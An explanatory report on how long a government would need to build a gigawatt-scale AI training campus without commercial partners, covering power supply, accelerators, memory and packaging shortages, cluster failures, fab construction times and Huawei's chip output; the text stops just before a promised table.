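# How long a government would need to build a gigawatt-scale AI training site, and what industry it would need

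## What a gigawatt training site contains, and three ways a state could get one

Companies train the most capable AI models on campuses of data-center buildings, where hundreds of thousands of specialised chips can work together on a single calculation. The largest campuses in late 2026 can supply their computers with about a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts), roughly the demand of a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company filings. The five largest in its dataset all belong to the American companies SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. A government that wanted one without an AI laboratory or cloud company as a partner would have to find the chips, electricity, buildings and people. How long that takes depends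 on what it can buy or commandeer and what it would have to make.

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. The proposal was more commercial than the comparison suggests. The commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, along with a priority rating, which legally obliges a supplier to fill a government order before other orders. According to ThePrint, commissioner Jacob Helberg called energy infrastructure a significant bottleneck and suggested that faster permits for data centers might show what a public-private partnership could do.

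The Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme led by the US Department of Energy, has also drawn comparison with the Manhattan Project and relies on industry too. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and similar resources. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

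The question also matters for proposals to restrain AI. If an agreement capped what companies may train but did not cover governments, state programmes could continue, and the cap's effect would depend partly on how quickly a state could manage without the companies. At least one duty now under discussion in Washington would fall on the laboratories. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter of a new White House task force proposes to examine whether laboratories should have to report security breaches to the government.

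### From the power line to the chip

A campus can get electricity from the public grid, from power plants that supply it directly (on-site generation), or from both. Interconnection is the study, approval and construction that a grid operator requires before it connects a new load or power plant. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses, was to start on its own gas turbines and then draw on the grid as it grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, the owner placed gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the owner may have done this to get approval faster.

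The supply then passes through a substation, which lowers the transmission line's voltage to a level the campus can distribute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that even a site that starts on its own turbines will almost always connect to the grid at some point, so it needs a substation too. Abilene has two: a 200 MW substation, enough for the first two of its eight buildings, and a 1 GW substation for the larger campus.

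The site also has backup power, usually from rows of diesel generators along the sides of the buildings. Plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 generators. Operators often install enough to power the whole site at peak demand, though Epoch AI finds that the largest campuses increasingly install much less backup capacity. Colossus 2 also has a battery facility.

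Power in the halls goes to racks, metal cabinets that hold the computers. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, an industry standard, is a little over two metres tall, takes up about half a square metre of floor and holds 72 processors. It draws more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does no AI work.

Most of that power goes to the accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI training. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same job. An accelerator's processor dies are made in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that very few firms make in volume. Another factory step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor dies and the HBM into one working accelerator. A shortage at any of these stages would leave a state with data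 halls but too few accelerators to fill them.

A network of cables and switches connects the accelerators. They keep exchanging intermediate results during training, so a slow or broken link can delay the rest, and designers pack the chips densely partly to keep the connections short. One training run can span distant campuses, but the links between them add points of failure. In late 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years, though it said this was far from clear.

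Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. In most modern AI data centers, a liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit. That circuit releases the heat outdoors, either through cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or through air-cooled chillers, which blow outside air over refrigerant coils and lose much less water. The Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, is an exception because it relies on outside air and has no large external cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

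Cooling equipment also reveals most such sites, because it has to stand in the open and is large enough to identify and measure from orbit. Construction involves thousands of workers from several organisations, and vetting them all is hard. For both reasons, Epoch AI considers the Manhattan Project a poor analogy. A state could classify what it trained there much more easily than it could hide the site.

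### How much computing a gigawatt holds

Published sizes for the same campus can differ by 40% because some sources report IT power and others report facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. Facility power adds cooling and losses, and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. Epoch AI assumes the lower factor for companies such as Google and Amazon and the higher one for most others. It estimates that each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power, so the eight buildings total 824 MW of IT power and almost 1,200 MW of facility power. From here on, a "gigawatt-class site" means one with about 1 GW of IT power, which needs a supply of 1.2 to 1.4 GW.

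The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a cluster's computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same on-paper performance. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the cluster's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The measure doesn't account for memory, networking or how busy the software keeps the chips, so two clusters with equal H100e can train models at different speeds.

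The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the three largest known sites in November 2026, and for two smaller ones that use other chips. The last column shows computing power divided by IT power.

| Site | Accelerators | IT power | H100e | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Memphis) | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million |
| New Carlisle (Indiana) | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
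| Stargate Abilene (Texas) | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| Colossus 1 (Memphis) | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 0.81 million |
| Huawei Horinger (China) | Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 0.48 million |

The ranking of the largest sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, puts New Carlisle first because it lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW; the dataset page from the end of that month has the higher figure. Epoch AI also reports that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. The database may also be missing larger sites, since it covers perhaps 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%, though a campus this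 big is harder to miss than a small one.

How much computing a gigawatt provides therefore depends heavily on whose chips are used. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, provides about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. The first cluster at Colossus 2 illustrates this: it had about 110,000 processors on 239 MW of IT power and amounted to 278,000 H100e. Each processor used about 2.2 kW, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and had the computing power of about two and a half H100s. At that rate, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 460,000 processors in about 6,400 racks.

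Trainium2 gives about 0.8 million H100e per gigawatt, using many more, much smaller chips. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and Epoch AI matches that number to seven buildings with 398 MW. At that ratio, a gigawatt site would need about 1.25 million chips. The newer Trainium3 should narrow the gap, since projected figures for the next fourteen buildings work out to a little over 1 million H100e per gigawatt.

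Horinger matters most to a state without access to American chips. With hardware like Horinger's, such a state would need about 2.5 GW of IT power to match one gigawatt of Blackwell, and so two and a half times the generation and cooling. This figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the estimate of Horinger's capacity was cut on 6 November from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e, with a smaller cut in power, after a recount of the chips.

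Epoch AI uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Its page on New Carlisle gives a cost of $39.3 billion, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives $31.2 billion. Epoch AI calculated both figures by multiplying the site's power by the $38 billion rate, so they don't independently confirm it. At the same rate, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion.

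The rate is the same whichever chips a site uses and whenever it opened, but actual prices vary with the hardware deal, local wages and tax breaks. The listed costs don't include power plants, so a state that built its own would probably pay more. The fall from the $44 billion Epoch AI quoted in 2025 is mostly due to a change of denominator. The older figure was per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI assumes IT power is about 1.14 times server power, so it is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

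Even so, the order of magnitude shows that current public programmes are far below this scale. The $5 billion that federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission would pay for about 130 MW if all of it went into a training site.

The power needed for a frontier training site is also rising. Epoch AI expects five campuses to pass 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2028, led by Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 2,263 MW. In late 2025 it extrapolated that, if the trend held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, or about 2 GW of Blackwell chips. A state that starts on a gigawatt-class site now and takes several years to build it may finish with a site that is no longer at the frontier.

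### What "without commercial partners" can mean

At Abilene, OpenAI uses the computers, Oracle owns the chips, Crusoe develops the campus, the construction firm Mortenson worked on it, and Nvidia supplied the processors. A state that says it will do without commercial partners could mean any or all of these companies, and how long it would need to build a site depends on which ones it does without.

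If the state drops only the AI laboratory, the site stays the same and the construction schedule stays roughly the same. The state has to replace the staff who know how to run a training job across hundreds of thousands of chips, and it can recruit them during construction.

If the state also does without a cloud company, it takes on Oracle's job of securing the accelerators, installing them, getting them to work as one machine and keeping them running. A single organisation can do both jobs. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and trains its own models there, while also serving Anthropic and Cursor. But its engineers had already built Colossus 1, and most governments would not have engineers with that experience.

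On the literal reading, which allows no companies at all, the state would have to make processors, HBM, turbines, transformers and chillers itself, and in many cases first build the factories that make them. How strict this condition is depends on the country. By the commission's count, state-owned enterprises accounted for 54% of the market value of the 100 largest firms on Chinese exchanges in June 2024, and the Chinese government could reasonably regard some of its suppliers as its own organisations.

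### Contracting, compelling, producing

On the contracting route, the state owns the site and the cluster, and companies supply and build them under ordinary contracts. The state does without the laboratory and the cloud company but still needs Nvidia, the turbine makers and the builders. Any state can attempt this if it has the money and any export licences the chips require. The drawback is that the state waits behind customers who order more, order earlier and already have staff in the supplier's factory.

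In the compulsion route, a state uses legal powers to jump those queues or take over existing capacity. A priority rating like the one the commission proposed moves one order forward and another back, but it doesn't increase what the factories can produce. Taking over a finished campus could in principle give a state a gigawatt without any construction, provided the operators keep working there. Only a government with such a campus in its jurisdiction can do this, and the five largest known ones are all in the United States.

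On the state-production route, the state's own organisations make the chips and build the power plant and the buildings. Only this route satisfies the literal reading, and only this route is open to a country that suppliers refuse to serve and that has nothing at home to seize. The chips are the hardest part. Many governments have built power stations and large halls, but very few countries have a fab that could make a competitive accelerator.

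Real projects would mix the three. A government might build its own halls, buy transformers abroad and compel a domestic utility to connect the site before other customers. Much of this work can proceed at the same time, so adding up the durations of the tasks would overstate the total. The shortest possible duration is set by the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks in which a delay to any one delays the whole project. That chain includes the fab if the state cannot obtain accelerators, and otherwise may include the grid connection, the turbines or the halls.

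## Buying the accelerators and making them work as one machine

On the contracting route, the state's largest purchase is the roughly 1.2 million H100e needed to fill a gigawatt-class site. That is comparable to the total a leading AI laboratory had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e at that date, with OpenAI perhaps narrowly ahead and Anthropic well behind.

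### From contract to delivered rack

Most governments would have to place the order with Nvidia. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the companies in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales. Google came second with 976,000 and Amazon shipped 221,000, but both build their chips mainly for their own data centers. AMD sells to outsiders, but it shipped only 226,000 H100e that quarter, and at that rate the order would take its whole output for more than a year.

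Nvidia designs accelerators and pays other companies to make them. The processor dies come from TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a company that makes chips to its customers' designs). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for chips this advanced. Even so, shortages are more likely in memory and packaging than in processor dies. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the main kind of advanced packaging. TSMC can make more AI processors by using wafers that would have gone to other products, whereas the memory and packaging lines already produce almost entirely for AI.

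SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM. SK hynix has almost half the market, according to figures from the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). But another bank, Bernstein, thinks Samsung's HBM revenue may have overtaken SK hynix's in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

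Nearly all high-end accelerators go through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Industry analysts expect TSMC to have capacity for 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 13,000 to 16,000 three years earlier. Packaging can't start until the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has arrived, so late deliveries hold up finished processors.

Even with no competing orders, an order that begins with blank wafers would take roughly five months at minimum. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip, and Nvidia's chips probably need something similar. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the processor dies about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the accelerator. TSMC processes the wafers before those ten weeks begin. Testing and cutting the wafers then takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly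 and testing take about eight. Nvidia could deliver sooner only by diverting chips that it had already started for another customer.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into racks with power supplies, coolant pipes and internal cabling. This assembly is difficult, and Nvidia had problems manufacturing its 72-processor Blackwell rack. Any customer taking an early batch of a new design risks similar delays.

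### How large the order is

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, totaling 23 million H100e. An order for 1.2 million H100e is 5.2% of that total, or 19 days of output. Epoch AI says in *AI chip sales* that it is more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in those for other companies because Nvidia reports its revenue and has disclosed some shipments.

The 19-day estimate is probably low. Counted in chips, the order is about 460,000 Blackwell processors, which is 7.8% of the 5.9 million, or 28 days. The two estimates differ partly because Nvidia's 2026 output includes Rubin, the more powerful generation that follows Blackwell. They also differ because the 23 million figure is based on "total processing power", which credits newer chips for their speed at 4-bit arithmetic, while the 1.2 million figure covers only 8-bit arithmetic.

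Nvidia's revenue provides another check. Epoch AI puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia reported in November that its data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The order would equal 24% of that quarter's revenue, or 22 days of sales. Nvidia's share would be slightly smaller, because some of the $26 billion would go to other suppliers. All three methods give three to four weeks.

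No supplier would sell a full month's production to one new customer. If Nvidia gave the state a tenth of its output, delivery would take six to nine months, and at a twentieth it would take more than a year. Slow delivery may not matter much if the builders finish the halls one at a time, since accelerators that arrive before their hall is ready would lose value in a warehouse.

The order also becomes a smaller share of the industry's output each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the combined computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. By 2028, Nvidia alone might produce nearly 100 million H100e a year, and 1.2 million would be little more than 1% of that. But a gigawatt of newer chips provides more computing power. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, so a state that fills its site in 2028 would need several times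 1.2 million H100e to keep up with companies using the same power.

### The place in the queue

World production capacity is large enough for a state to buy a gigawatt of accelerators without straining it, but other customers have already reserved most of the output. The evidence for this is clearest for memory chips.

On 28 October 2026, SK hynix told investors that its HBM and DRAM (the ordinary memory chips stacked to make HBM) were "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that 14 major customers, including leading cloud companies, have signed supply agreements lasting up to five years. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) adds that customers are asking for more than twice what the company can supply. It also reports that SK hynix has already settled HBM volumes and prices for 2027 and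 uses deposits to make sure planned purchases become real orders.

The other two makers are in a similar position. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who say that manufacturers had finished most of their allocation talks for 2027 by early August. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* (鲍, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, adds that July and August were the decisive months, that buyers typically got 60% to 70% of what they wanted, and that cloud companies paid deposits to secure their share. Some smaller buyers didn't know that the talks were under way. Those who did know kept quiet because they feared that more bidders would leave less for them. A government procurement office that publishes a tender and waits for bids is badly suited to this market.

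The contracts do not fully support the phrase "sold out", however. SK hynix (2026) states that long-term agreements cover more than 50% of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It will use the rest flexibly as the market changes, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, and the claim that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 includes volumes that customers are still negotiating. A memory maker also has an interest in making supply look scarce while it negotiates prices. But outside analysts see a shortage too. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, relays a forecast that supply will cover only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027. A rich latecomer may still be able to buy memory, but probably at a high price and by displacing another buyer.

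Packaging supply looks less tight. In October, TSMC reported strong demand for its CoWoS packaging and said it would ensure enough capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Nvidia is also paying to expand it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and billions more for capacity at SPIL, another packaging company.

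A state that buys finished Nvidia systems doesn't have to negotiate for memory or packaging, because Nvidia has already done so, but it does have to persuade Nvidia to sell. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, mostly through multiyear memory deals in the latest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of that, $203 billion falls in the financial year ending in January 2028. A government designing its own accelerator would have to bid against Nvidia for every part.

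Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that demand still exceeded supply. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-center revenue. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and that growth is the best evidence that a newcomer can buy from Nvidia. However, a government wanting $26 billion of equipment within one quarter would be ordering more than half as much as this whole group bought. Spreading the order over a year would make it much easier to fill.

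The evidence for prepayment is weaker for accelerators than for memory. Nvidia has disclosed that it is absorbing higher component costs to honour existing purchase orders at agreed prices, so customers must have ordered far enough ahead for costs to rise afterwards. Nvidia plans new prices for its next financial year, so a state ordering now would probably pay more than the companies that ordered earlier.

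These dates suggest that a government signing at the end of 2026 would have missed the memory makers' main allocation round for 2027. If its order depended on the next round, in mid-2027, the accelerators would arrive during 2028, between one and two years after the contract. If Nvidia instead filled the order using memory it already had under contract, the first racks could arrive within about six months, but another customer would wait longer. Nvidia would make that choice on commercial grounds unless a government had the legal power to make it.

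### Joining thousands of racks

A delivered rack is already a small supercomputer. In Nvidia's current rack, all 72 accelerators can simultaneously send 900 gigabytes a second each to the others over copper cables while receiving data at the same rate. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes a second per accelerator, according to Epoch AI. Engineers therefore divide a training job so that the accelerators that exchange the most data are in the same rack and only the less frequent exchanges cross the slower network.

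A gigawatt site has about 6,400 such racks, and the slower network has to reach all of them. Large clusters connect their racks through layers of switches, with each rack linked to the first layer and each layer linked to the next. For the network to carry full traffic between any two racks, every layer needs about as many links as there are accelerators. With 460,000 accelerators and three layers, that is about 1.4 million links, most of them optical. Each optical link has a module at both ends, and these modules use power and fail fairly often. Operators can spend less on the upper layers by accepting congestion there, but then the software has to account for where each chip sits.

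As racks arrive, crews connect them to power, coolant and the network. To finish in six months at a steady pace, they would have to install about 35 a day. The operator next runs the equipment at full load for hours or days, a step called burn-in, so that weak parts fail before training begins. Engineers then test larger and larger groups of racks together. A slow chip can be more trouble than a dead one, because it slows the whole job without triggering an error.

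Experienced operators can do this quickly. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin, its newest system, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware. This is a supplier's claim about its best customers, and it covers getting the first systems working, not a whole gigawatt. For a government's first cluster, two to four months after the last racks arrive seems a reasonable allowance, though there is no public case to check it against. The first usable computing would come sooner, because the government could start training in one building while crews filled the next.

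### Failures and the people who deal with them

Parts keep failing after burn-in, which is a serious problem in a cluster this large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta was training a large language model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times over 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because the job regularly saved its progress and automated tools handled most restarts.

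Meta's rate equals one interruption for every 2,100 days of a single chip's operation. At that rate, a job on 460,000 chips would stop about 220 times a day, or once every six or seven minutes. If each restart took five minutes, the site would lose more than two-fifths of its time. Blackwell racks may fail more or less often than Meta's H100 servers, so these figures are only rough, but stopping the whole job whenever one part breaks clearly won't work at this scale. The operator has to keep spare racks ready, save progress often, and write software that lets the healthy groups continue when a faulty one drops out.

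The repair work doesn't need an enormous workforce. At Meta's rate, the site would have about 170 hardware faults a day. If each technician could handle four in a shift, around 45 would be needed each day, and a state could train them during construction. The site would also need network engineers and staff to monitor the power and cooling.

Far fewer people know how to keep one training job running efficiently across hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and most of them work for the companies that the state has decided to do without. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has strong engineers, but according to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's less mature software, so a state that buys Nvidia systems would start from a better position. It would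 still have to solve the problems that appear only at a size few organisations have reached.

Some governments can draw on staff who already run large computing systems. The US Department of Energy's laboratories run supercomputers with tens of thousands of accelerators, and because contractors manage most of those laboratories, they have more freedom over pay than an ordinary ministry. Their staff know about burn-in, large networks and failing parts, but have less experience of month-long training runs on ten times as many chips. The government would probably hire a few dozen specialists from industry to lead a larger team from the laboratories. A country without such laboratories would have to recruit almost everyone abroad or pay the equipment suppliers to operate the cluster for the first year or two.

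A government that hires early can have the new team practise on a smaller cluster during the one to two years before the main delivery. If it waits until the racks arrive, it will own tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware that none of its staff can use well.

### What money doesn't settle

A state without a chip industry that takes the contracting route depends on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. Those governments can block even finished chips by refusing export licences. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, and probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once exports were approved. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so this stock was more than half of what a gigawatt-class site would need. Nvidia's latest revenue forecast still excludes data-center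 computing sales to China. A government friendly to the United States would have better prospects, but it would need US approval to last through months of deliveries.

Buyers outside the United States also have a small share of the market. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. One gigawatt would be a large addition for almost any of them, and hard to present to Washington as a routine purchase.

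After delivery, the state depends on the supplier less, but it still needs replacements. Meta traced 59% of its unexpected interruptions to the accelerators, which implies that about a tenth of the accelerators would have a fault in a year. Many of these faults clear after a reset or a repair, so the state would need to replace fewer than a tenth. Buying 5% to 10% more accelerators than the site needs would probably keep it running for at least a year under an embargo. At Epoch AI's rate, that would cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. The state would need similar stocks of optical modules, switches, pumps and power supplies, since a cluster can also stop for lack of a cheap part.

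Software is harder to stockpile. The cluster relies on Nvidia's drivers, its arithmetic and communication libraries, and the firmware in its chips and switches. If support ended, the installed versions would keep working, but the state would have to find and fix new faults itself, often without the source code, and adapt its training programs without Nvidia's help. Nvidia improves this software partly by working with frontier laboratories, whose demanding workloads expose weak points. A state cluster cut off from updates would gradually fall behind identical hardware elsewhere, and when its accelerators wore out, the state would have to find a supplier again.

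## Making the chips without foreign or commercial suppliers

If suppliers refuse to sell accelerators to a government, or the government refuses to rely on them, it has to make its own. No country can currently do every step itself. American companies design the best accelerators, but most of the processor dies come from Taiwan, most of the memory from South Korea and the most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands. China has gone furthest towards doing without foreign suppliers, because export controls left it little choice, and its experience is the best guide to how long state production would take.

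### What a state has to master

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits by projecting a pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch material away or add it. Finer patterns let a chip hold more transistors. For the finest layers of Nvidia's processors, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn the idea into a product. A single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for a Georgetown University research centre.

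A fab without EUV can use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes. Each pass adds time and defects, and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. China's leading foundry, SMIC, works this way because export controls keep EUV machines out of the country. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI doubts that China will have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030.

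A government that has the machines still needs engineers to work out how to use them. Making a modern processor takes roughly a thousand steps, each with its own temperatures, gases and timings, and these settings have to work together. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, almost none of the chips would work, while at 99.9% about 37% would.

A wafer also spends about three months in the fab, so engineers may wait that long to learn whether a change to an early step helped. People who have run similar production lines know which settings matter and what a particular defect probably means, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. Even with the best equipment, inexperienced staff would produce scrap, probably for years.

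The yield, or share of chips that work, falls quickly as chips get larger, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of chips working at 800 square millimetres, about the size of each of the two dies in an Nvidia Blackwell processor. In mid-2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that SMIC's yield was below 50% on its 7 nm process (the name of a chip generation, no longer a measurement), compared with 90% at TSMC. A government can accept such a yield if cost doesn't matter, but it then needs nearly twice as many wafers and the machines to process them.

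HBM needs a second industry, in which a manufacturer makes ordinary memory dies, grinds them down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts vertical channels through them for the wiring and bonds eight or more into a stack. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks and the processor dies side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring. A mistake at this stage can waste all the good parts in the package. China is better placed in packaging than in lithography or memory because its companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades.

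All of these factories also need a steady supply of pure chemicals and gases. Many have a limited shelf life, as VerWey points out, so a government can't rely on stockpiles to get through a long embargo. He also cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and that a leading one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, three chipmakers lost production for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million.

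### From groundbreaking to working chips

Building a fab takes about two years. VerWey examined about 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020 and found an average of 682 days between the start of construction and the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. China averaged 701 days and the Americas 736.

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when the average was 642 days in Taiwan and 675 in China. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* claims that an American fab takes twice as long to build as a Taiwanese one, whereas VerWey's figures for the 2010s imply 43% longer. Permits may explain part of the difference between these estimates, because VerWey counts only from the start of construction.

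These averages are a poor guide to how long a state's first accelerator fab would take. They cover fabs for all kinds of chips, many of them far simpler than an accelerator, and include only the time until production starts, which can be long before the yield is good. Many of the builders were also companies that had already built similar fabs elsewhere.

Equipment also costs more than construction. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* attributes only 10% to 15% of the lifetime cost of making chips to construction and about 35% to equipment. Being good at large building projects therefore helps a government with only the easier part of making chips.

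TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows how long an experienced chipmaker can take to start production in a new country. The company broke ground in April 2021 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. The fab used a process that TSMC already ran at high volume in Taiwan, but the project still fell a year behind schedule, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. TSMC blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan and sent newly hired American engineers there for training. When the fab started making processor wafers for Nvidia, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

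A government's position would be closer to that of Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 that had never made a chip. The Japanese state has promised it more than 1.7 trillion yen, or about $11 billion. Rapidus licensed a 2 nm process from IBM and sent its engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York, to learn it. Construction began in September 2023, and the pilot line started up in April 2025. Those 19 months are almost exactly the Japanese average in VerWey's data. But Rapidus doesn't plan volume production until its 2027 financial year, at least two years after the pilot line started, because it needs that time to make the process reliable enough to sell chips.

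Rapidus also has help that a state working alone would lack, including an American process and an EUV machine from ASML. If it meets its target, it will reach volume production about five years after its founding. A newcomer without such partners would probably take much longer. SMIC, founded in 2000, took about two decades to make its first 7 nm chips, even though it could buy most foreign equipment for nearly all of that time.

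### China's output, and where the parts come from

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce that year. At the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure would be only 6%.

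At that rate, Huawei would need about 16 months to make the 1.2 million H100e for a gigawatt-class site if it supplied no other customers. If the state took half of the output, it would need to wait two years and nine months.

Outsiders don't know Huawei's output precisely. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* collects estimates for 2025 that range from 200,000 chips, the US Commerce Department's figure, to 400,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. For 2026, McGuire assumed one million chips in his median case and two million in a deliberately aggressive one. If the chips had the average performance in Epoch AI's estimate, one million a year would fill the site in two years, and two million would fill it in one. McGuire argues for keeping US export controls and may be inclined to stress how well they work, but his aggressive case gives Huawei about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026,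 close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Much of this output uses foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, in breach of export controls. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on HBM took effect.

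Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows its estimate of this year's production by source of memory. The last column is calculated from each chip's peak speed, and its total differs slightly from 880,000 because of rounding.

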